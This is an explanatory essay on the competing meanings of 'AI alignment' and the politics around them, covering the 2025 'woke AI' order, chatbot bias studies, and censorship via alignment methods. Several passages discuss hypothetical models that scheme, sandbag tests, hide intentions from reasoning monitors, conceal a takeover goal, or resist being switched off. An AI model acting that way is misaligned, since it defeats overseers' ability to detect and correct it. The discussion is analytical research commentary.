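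They answered the stereotypes by listing beliefs that both groups share: technology companies usually fail to take their responsibilities seriously, competition makes this worse, and governments need to regulate AI. An independent audit, for example, could look for both discrimination and dangerous capabilities. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the two concerns must compete, but it doesn't answer the objection to the word, because a bank can still say "misalignment" when it means discrimination.

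### How separate are the two research communities?

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often AI safety and ethics researchers work together. They treated both groups as researchers on alignment. They say safety researchers see alignment as a problem of control, while ethics researchers see it as a problem of justice. This adds a social sense of the word, in which AI is aligned if it avoids bias, misinformation and other harms to society when people deploy it.

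They started with 102,329 papers published at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched for 114 terms typical of safety research and 102 typical of ethics research, then had a language model discard papers that matched a term but weren't relevant, which left 6,442. To map who had written with whom, they kept the 4,564 authors with at least two papers and labeled each one as safety, ethics or mixed by the terms their papers matched.

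About 83 percent of the links between co-authors joined people with the same label. Chains of five or fewer co-author links connected 16.9 percent of the possible pairs of a safety author and an ethics author, compared with 21.5 percent when the researchers shuffled the labels at random. The best-connected 1 percent of authors lay on 58 percent of the shortest paths between the two groups. That figure was still 53 percent with shuffled labels, so most of it reflects how a few prolific people connect the network as a whole.

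The study shows that the two groups seldom write papers together. Roytburg and Miller deliberately counted co-authorship instead of citations, so the study does not measure how often the groups read or cite each other. It also left out journals, company reports and papers that appeared only online, where people worried about a takeover publish much of their work. About half of the authors in the network were mixed, which suggests that many researchers use both vocabularies even if few projects bring specialists from both sides together.

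### "Whose human values?"

Marc Andreessen made a different objection in a June 2023 essay for his venture capital firm, a16z. If AI is supposed to be aligned with human values, he asked, "Whose human values?" He thought they would be those of a small coastal elite in the United States, and told readers not to let the "thought police" suppress AI.

Andreessen accepted that every platform has to restrict something, such as child pornography or incitement to violence. But he thought that once a company has a system for removing the worst material, governments and activists always demand that it remove more. He had watched this happen at social media companies' "trust and safety" departments, and he saw the same campaigns against hate speech and misinformation moving to AI. He expected AI to become the "control layer for everything", so he thought rules about what it may say would matter far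 more than rules about social media posts.

People worried about an AI takeover introduced the term "AI alignment", but Andreessen wrote that people who feared AI would kill everyone had called their subject "AI safety", and that "AI alignment" was a newer term from people worried about harm to society. The Gradient essay also traced much of the field's vocabulary to forums where people discussed existential risk. Andreessen was right that some people worried about existential risk were frustrated by the word's new meaning and had proposed "AI notkilleveryoneism" instead. The connection he drew with speech rules was also real, since Anthropic's "harmless" already covered offensive language.

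The mistake makes it look as if alignment was a campaign for content moderation from the start, and a reader who believed this might dismiss research on preventing an AI takeover as censorship. Andreessen dismissed that research for a separate reason, arguing that AI is not alive and so cannot want anything. But a chess program can take its opponent's queen without being alive, and the worry about takeover is likewise about what a system does in pursuit of an objective.

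Andreessen's objection to speech rules applies to content policies, not to the methods that enforce them. The same training can make a chatbot more cautious or more blunt, as Christiano had pointed out when he warned of a backlash. Andreessen could answer that a tool for controlling speech is dangerous whoever holds it. That is a serious worry, but a developer cannot avoid it by skipping the training, because a model that only imitates the internet also favors some opinions over others.

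### The order against "woke AI"

Two years later, the complaint about biased chatbots became federal policy when President Donald Trump signed an executive order against "woke AI" on 23 July 2025. He said that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) gives examples of such AI, including an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings.

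The order applies only to language models that the government buys. Those models must give truthful answers and indicate uncertainty. They must also be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", and developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them. A company can meet this last requirement by disclosing its instructions to the model, so it doesn't have to remove every political judgment. If a company breaks the contract and fails to fix the problem, it must pay to take the model out of service.

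The Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute, argued that the order would itself promote censorship. The order's text gives some support for this, because it calls for neutrality but also condemns diversity, equity and inclusion as a destructive ideology and objects to ideas including "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism". A company that wanted government contracts might train its model to avoid those subjects. Andreessen had predicted that governments would press for control over what AI says, and in this case the pressure came from opponents of "woke" speech rules.

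The order never mentions "alignment", but the instructions for carrying it out use the word in yet another sense. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies to check "the alignment of such models with" the order's principles before using free, open-source models. For models they buy, agencies must at least request the developer's rules on acceptable use, a technical summary, guidance for users and a way to report biased answers. They may also ask for the results of the company's own bias tests. Hickok (2026) criticized the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for doing little about existing contracts.

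The order was still in force in late 2026, but the General Services Administration (GSA), one of the main purchasing agencies, had softened its contract clause. The draft clause banned "partisan or ideological judgments". Software companies protested that language models produce probable answers and can't guarantee accurate ones. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), the final version dropped the ban and asked for "reasonable efforts" to make models answer factually. The clause became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October. The government can still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend its use at any time.

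Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law, greeted the change with "Hallelujah" and said it showed how unworkable the original requirement was (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, still worried that officials could call any opinion they disliked "ideological". The Defense Department kept closer to the original order. In a memo of 20 October, it told its buyers that compliance was mandatory and gave them sample contract language (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

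### Do chatbots lean left?

A government that wants to test for ideological content needs a way to measure it. In June 2026, The Washington Post asked several models more than two dozen questions about divisive political issues and checked whether each answer presented left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). Researchers at Dartmouth College and Stanford University had designed the questions to resemble what people might ask a chatbot.

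The model behind ChatGPT gave only left-leaning arguments on nearly every question, and only right-leaning arguments once. Google's Gemini presented both sides in more than 90 percent of its answers. Even Grok, which Elon Musk's company markets as having conservative views, used left-leaning arguments more often on average. 商傳媒's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, reports that 43 percent of answers from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments, 47 percent gave both sides, and none gave only right-leaning arguments.

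This is good evidence that several popular chatbots leaned left on these questions. But with about 29 questions, a single answer changes a model's score by more than three percentage points, and other questions might give a different result. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) concludes that the political bias researchers find in language models depends on how they measure it. A count of arguments also doesn't show whether they are true. If the evidence on a question strongly favors one side, a model that gives both sides equal space may be more neutral but less truthful, and the executive order requires both neutrality and truthfulness.

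The results support Andreessen's suspicion that chatbots favor some people's politics, but they don't show that anyone censored the other side. The Post tested only finished products, so it couldn't tell whether a model leaned left because of its training text, its raters' preferences or a deliberate instruction. To separate these causes, researchers would have to compare the same model before and after preference training and examine the company's instructions to its raters. Gemini's answers show that a chatbot doesn't have to take one side on most of these questions. If Google trained it to present both sides, that training was also alignment in the chatbot-training sense.

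## How the double meaning feeds the dispute over whether alignment is technical or political

Andreessen's question, "Whose human values?", is a short form of an argument that people with very different politics accept:

1. To align an AI is to fit it to someone's values.
2. People disagree about values.
3. Choosing some people's values over other people's, for a system that millions will use, is a political act.
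4. Therefore alignment is political.

The usual reply is Christiano's distinction between making an AI steerable and choosing its direction. On this view, engineers can do the first without doing the second.

The strength of the argument that alignment is political depends on what "alignment" means. The argument works well if the word means training a chatbot, because a developer has to tell raters what makes a good answer about abortion, and even "present both sides" is a position on how to treat the subject. The reply that RLHF can push a model in any direction is weaker here, because somebody chose the direction of any finished chatbot.

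If "alignment" means preventing a takeover, the argument's second step fails. The values in question are the wish to stay alive and in charge, which hardly anyone disputes. A team trying to stop a superintelligence from seizing power doesn't need a view on abortion, so the reply is much more convincing.

Intent alignment falls in between, because it requires an AI to do what its operator wants but doesn't say who the operator should be. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) similarly objects that the standard definitions mention "human intentions or values" without specifying whose. It concludes that alignment is more than an engineering problem, and that nobody can solve it just by working out the "correct" values.

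### Three concepts that compete

Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, sort the meanings more systematically. "Aligned" describes a relation between two things, so anyone who uses the word has to answer two questions: what do we want to align, and with what? They describe three common pairs of answers:

| Concept | What has to be aligned | With what |
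|---|---|---|
| Task Reliability | Behavior that a developer can measure on particular tasks | The developer's intentions |
| Social Judiciousness | AI systems as people actually use them | Some outside standard of what is good for society |
| Takeover Avoidance | The goals of a future, very capable AI | Goals that don't lead to a takeover |

Task Reliability includes the chatbot-training sense but also covers, for example, a program that describes photographs accurately. Social Judiciousness and Takeover Avoidance correspond to the social and takeover-avoidance senses.

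Other writers had already noticed that the word has several meanings, but Jha and colleagues add that the three ideals compete, because moving a system closer to one can move it further from another. Their main example is hallucination, a language model's tendency to state falsehoods as if they were facts. Someone worried about misinformation wants models to hallucinate less. But a model that makes fewer mistakes about the world may also make fewer about its own situation, such as whether people are testing it and what they are looking for. If the model had a hidden goal, this knowledge could help it scheme, or secretly pursue that goal while appearing to cooperate. It could also help the model deliberately fail a test of dangerous abilities.

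Jha and colleagues ask how much the abilities needed for scheming increase when developers reduce hallucination. They pose this as a question for experiment and don't claim to have observed an increase. Researchers could test a model for hallucination and for these abilities before and after the change. The answer may depend on how developers reduce hallucination, since a model can learn to say "I don't know" without learning anything new about its situation.

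As another example, they cite 2025 research in which OpenAI warned that training a model to keep bad intentions out of the reasoning it writes before answering can teach it to hide them. The reasoning would then look better to users but be less useful to anyone watching for a takeover attempt.

Jha and colleagues compare the ideals to "red all over" and "green all over", which nothing can be at the same time. But a model could be accurate, good for society and free of any goal that leads to a takeover. Their examples show only that some methods serve one ideal at the expense of another, much as heavier doors make a car safer but increase its fuel use. Such trade-offs are enough to make the ideals compete for researchers' attention, but other methods may serve several ideals at once, such as filtering the training data and having outsiders evaluate models, both of which Jha and colleagues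 mention.

### Three test cases

The three concepts give conflicting verdicts on each of the following systems:

| System | Task Reliability | Social Judiciousness | Takeover Avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot that follows its maker's partisan content policy | Aligned: it answers as its maker wants | Misaligned, at least for people who think the policy harms society | Aligned, unless it also has a dangerous goal |
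| A recommender that maximizes clicks as designed and polarizes its users | Aligned: it gets the clicks | Misaligned: it makes society more divided | Aligned: it isn't trying to take control |
| A faultlessly polite model that hides a goal of taking control | Aligned in every behavior its developer can measure | Aligned for as long as it behaves well | Misaligned |

Partisan chatbots already exist. *Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026), another paper from the same conference, discusses the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, which refuses to talk about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. Chinese rules from 2023 require AI-generated content to reflect "socialist core values". The refusal succeeds by the standard of Task Reliability, but most critics of censorship would call it a failure of Social Judiciousness. A supporter of the Chinese government could call it socially judicious, because that concept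 requires an outside standard but doesn't specify which one.

Grok is a messier case. Elon Musk announced that he would "fix" answers he disagreed with, and the chatbot's tone soon changed, apparently because of a new system prompt (the instructions a chatbot receives before the user's request). After being told to be more "politically incorrect", Grok also produced antisemitic answers and praised Hitler. If Musk's company didn't want those answers, Grok had failed by the standard of Task Reliability as well.

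Jha and colleagues count a system as misaligned under Takeover Avoidance if it "optimizes for undesirable effects in the real world", so the verdict on the recommender depends on whether polarization is its goal or a side effect. The recommender optimizes for clicks, and the polarization is a side effect. A vastly more capable system with the same goal might be dangerous, because it could get more clicks by stopping people from switching it off.

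These cases also call for different ways of settling a disagreement. Two people could know everything about how DeepSeek works and still disagree about it because of their views on censorship. To judge the recommender, they would need to find out how much it polarizes people and decide how much is too much. Almost everyone would condemn the polite model if they knew its goal, so the hard part is discovering that goal, which is a technical problem.

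### Is the dispute about takeover only about facts?

Jha and colleagues make a similar point in defense of the technical side. "Almost no one wishes for an AI takeover," they write, so researchers who prioritize another kind of alignment must do so because they find a takeover implausible, which would make the dispute over priorities a disagreement about facts.

This is largely right, but "must" is too strong. Someone could think a takeover is quite possible and still work on discrimination because they feel a stronger duty to people who are suffering now. And people who agree that a takeover would be terrible still have to decide how much to give up to prevent one. Suppose a five-year delay in AI development would cut the risk from 5 percent to 4 percent but also delay new medicines. Two people could agree on all of this and still disagree about whether to wait. Governments likewise argue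 about how much safety to demand from airlines, even though nobody wants plane crashes.

### Can the choice of values wait?

Christiano's reply also assumes that researchers can make an AI steerable first and leave the choice of values for later. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, calls this the "simple thesis" and doubts it. He agrees that alignment has a technical part, how to give an AI values, and a normative part, what values to give it. But he argues that the method used to instill values may favor some values over others.

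Gabriel's main example is reinforcement learning. Maximizing a reward over time closely resembles utilitarianism, the moral theory that the right action is the one that produces the most happiness overall. Theories of individual rights differ in that a right forbids certain actions even when they would increase total happiness. For instance, if a surgeon could save five patients by killing a sixth for his organs, counting lives would favor the killing, but the sixth patient's right to life would forbid it. Gabriel thought it might be hard to guarantee that a system built to maximize a score would respect rights. If so, engineers who chose reinforcement learning for technical reasons could have made a moral choice without noticing.

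Developers can't avoid the choice by having an AI learn values from human behavior, because they still have to decide whose behavior it should learn from and whether to leave out people such as sociopaths and fanatics. Even with a single user, an AI could follow the person's instructions, intentions, preferences or real interests, and these can conflict. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), in discussing Gabriel, points out that the data for some of these targets may be more expensive or less reliable, which affects what engineers can build. It also supports the technical side of the dispute by pointing out that getting an AI to do what just one person wants is already difficult.

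Gabriel wrote before chatbots became popular, and his example is now somewhat less convincing. Developers can now train a model on principles written in ordinary language, where "never kill an innocent person" is as easy to write as "maximize happiness". Ball and Hackemann note that a company can revise such principles with less effort than it takes to collect new ratings. That supports the simple thesis. Grok's behavior counts against it, because an instruction about political correctness led the model to express opinions about Hitler, which the instruction didn't mention. Developers can apparently give a model many different values, but not always exactly the ones they intended.

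*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, a 2025 review, takes a reasonable middle position. It argues that separating the technical from the normative is a convenient way to limit a research paper's scope, but hides how the two affect each other.

Gabriel proposed looking for principles that people with different beliefs could accept as fair, instead of for the true morality. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, objects that this only moves the problem from finding the right values to defining a fair process. But that could still be progress, since people who will never agree about abortion often accept the result of the same election.

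### Who gets to steer?

Even if the two tasks were separate, success at the technical one would have political effects, because it would give power to whoever steers the AI. A long exchange under Christiano's 2022 post about the backlash against alignment discussed this. The commenter who worried about a few companies sharing one ideology argued that they wouldn't need huge profits to become extremely powerful. They would have the kind of cultural influence universities and the media have now, but in far fewer hands. The commenter imagined an alternative in which AI advanced through decades of small discoveries instead of enormous training runs. Thousands of developers might then offer models of similar quality, and most people could find one that suited them.

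Christiano expected the law to prevent this and added that such companies would be an obvious political target. The commenter also asked why researchers shouldn't work on AI that serves the values of humanity as a whole, which might be less likely to concentrate power. Christiano found it implausible that a technique could work for all of humanity but not for part of it.

If he is right, the political side has a good reply to the steering wheel comparison. The engineer may not choose the destination, but there may be very few drivers, and everyone else has to go where they go. The commenter added that some people might consider such a concentration of power worse than extinction. Christiano had little sympathy for that view and said that anyone who would rather all humans lose power than some keep it should argue for this openly.

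In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) describe the same problem as a tradeoff. An AGI with the wrong goals might take over, but an obedient one could allow its owners to dominate everyone else. They argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely, though in principle other techniques could reduce one risk without increasing the other. They also recommend good governance and "AI control", limiting the damage an AI could do even if it were misaligned.

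Krueger also points out that solving alignment leaves open whose intentions count. In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, he suggests that competition may settle the question before anyone deliberately chooses an answer. Organizations tend to be somewhat selfish and short-sighted, and he warns that AI could inherit these traits because it is well aligned with the organizations.

### Alignment as a tool for censorship

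Ball and Hackemann, who are alignment researchers themselves, argue that the misuse of alignment methods has already begun. They call the field's methods "purpose-agnostic", meaning they work equally well for good and bad ends. A developer can remove unwanted text before training, train the model to refuse certain requests, and block forbidden answers in the finished product. Each step can keep a chatbot from explaining how to make a bomb or from discussing a massacre.

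China's internet regulator reportedly requires developers to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions that test whether a model gives "safe" answers, along with 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must refuse. About half of the prompts it must refuse concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. The procedure is the same as in ordinary safety training, with a different list of forbidden subjects.

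One objection Ball and Hackemann consider is that governments don't need alignment to censor AI, because they can ban a model. But a ban is easy to notice, while someone who gets a slanted answer may never know what is missing. A libertarian might instead want alignment research to stop, and might welcome jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) as insurance for freedom of information. Ball and Hackemann don't want the research to stop, because AI without safeguards would help criminals and could endanger vulnerable users. They call for independent audits, competition between developers and better tests for censorship.

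Their evidence is about chatbots, so it supports the claim that alignment in the sense of chatbot training is political. It is less relevant to research on preventing an AI takeover. For example, a method for detecting hidden goals would be of limited use to a censor who wants to suppress a news story. But making a superintelligence obey its operator in everything would be far more useful to a dictator than any list of forbidden subjects. So the political objection applies to takeover research mainly when researchers try to prevent a takeover by making AI obey its operator.

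### Which kind of alignment should an auditor check?

The ambiguity causes a practical problem in law, because a regulator who orders an "alignment audit" without specifying the kind could get the wrong one. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, mentions "alignment with human intent" and calls for evaluations with suitable technical tools. Jha and colleagues object that its auditing rules don't distinguish between the different kinds of alignment. To look for demographic bias, an auditor might compare a model's answers about different groups of people. To find out whether a model can copy itself to other computers without help, the auditor would have to let it try in a secure setting.

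The Act is somewhat clearer than this criticism suggests. The passage on the European Commission's *Recital 110* page treats "alignment with human intent" as a control issue and lists self-replication, discrimination and disinformation as separate risks, so the word is used there in something close to the takeover-avoidance sense. But an annex to the Act requires providers of the most powerful models to describe any changes made to those models, "including alignment and fine-tuning", which is the chatbot-training sense.

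Companies can sign a code of practice to help show that they comply with the Act. According to a summary by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the code requires companies to always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Companies must identify for themselves any other risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, so discrimination is not one of the risks that every company must assess. CDT (2024), a digital rights group, had complained that the first draft neglected proven harms to fundamental rights in favor of "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood".

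The code also requires companies to tell regulators how they intend a model to behave, including which topics it should refuse. In *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, Chan (2026) argues that this requirement covers only behavior that significantly affects the major risks, but that companies should give regulators the system prompts for all their products. Chan's example is Grok 4, whose chat version had an instruction to take a "non-partisan viewpoint" on some political questions, while the version for outside developers did not. With both prompts, a regulator could see what the company wanted from each version, but would still have to decide whether a partisan chatbot was a risk worth acting on.
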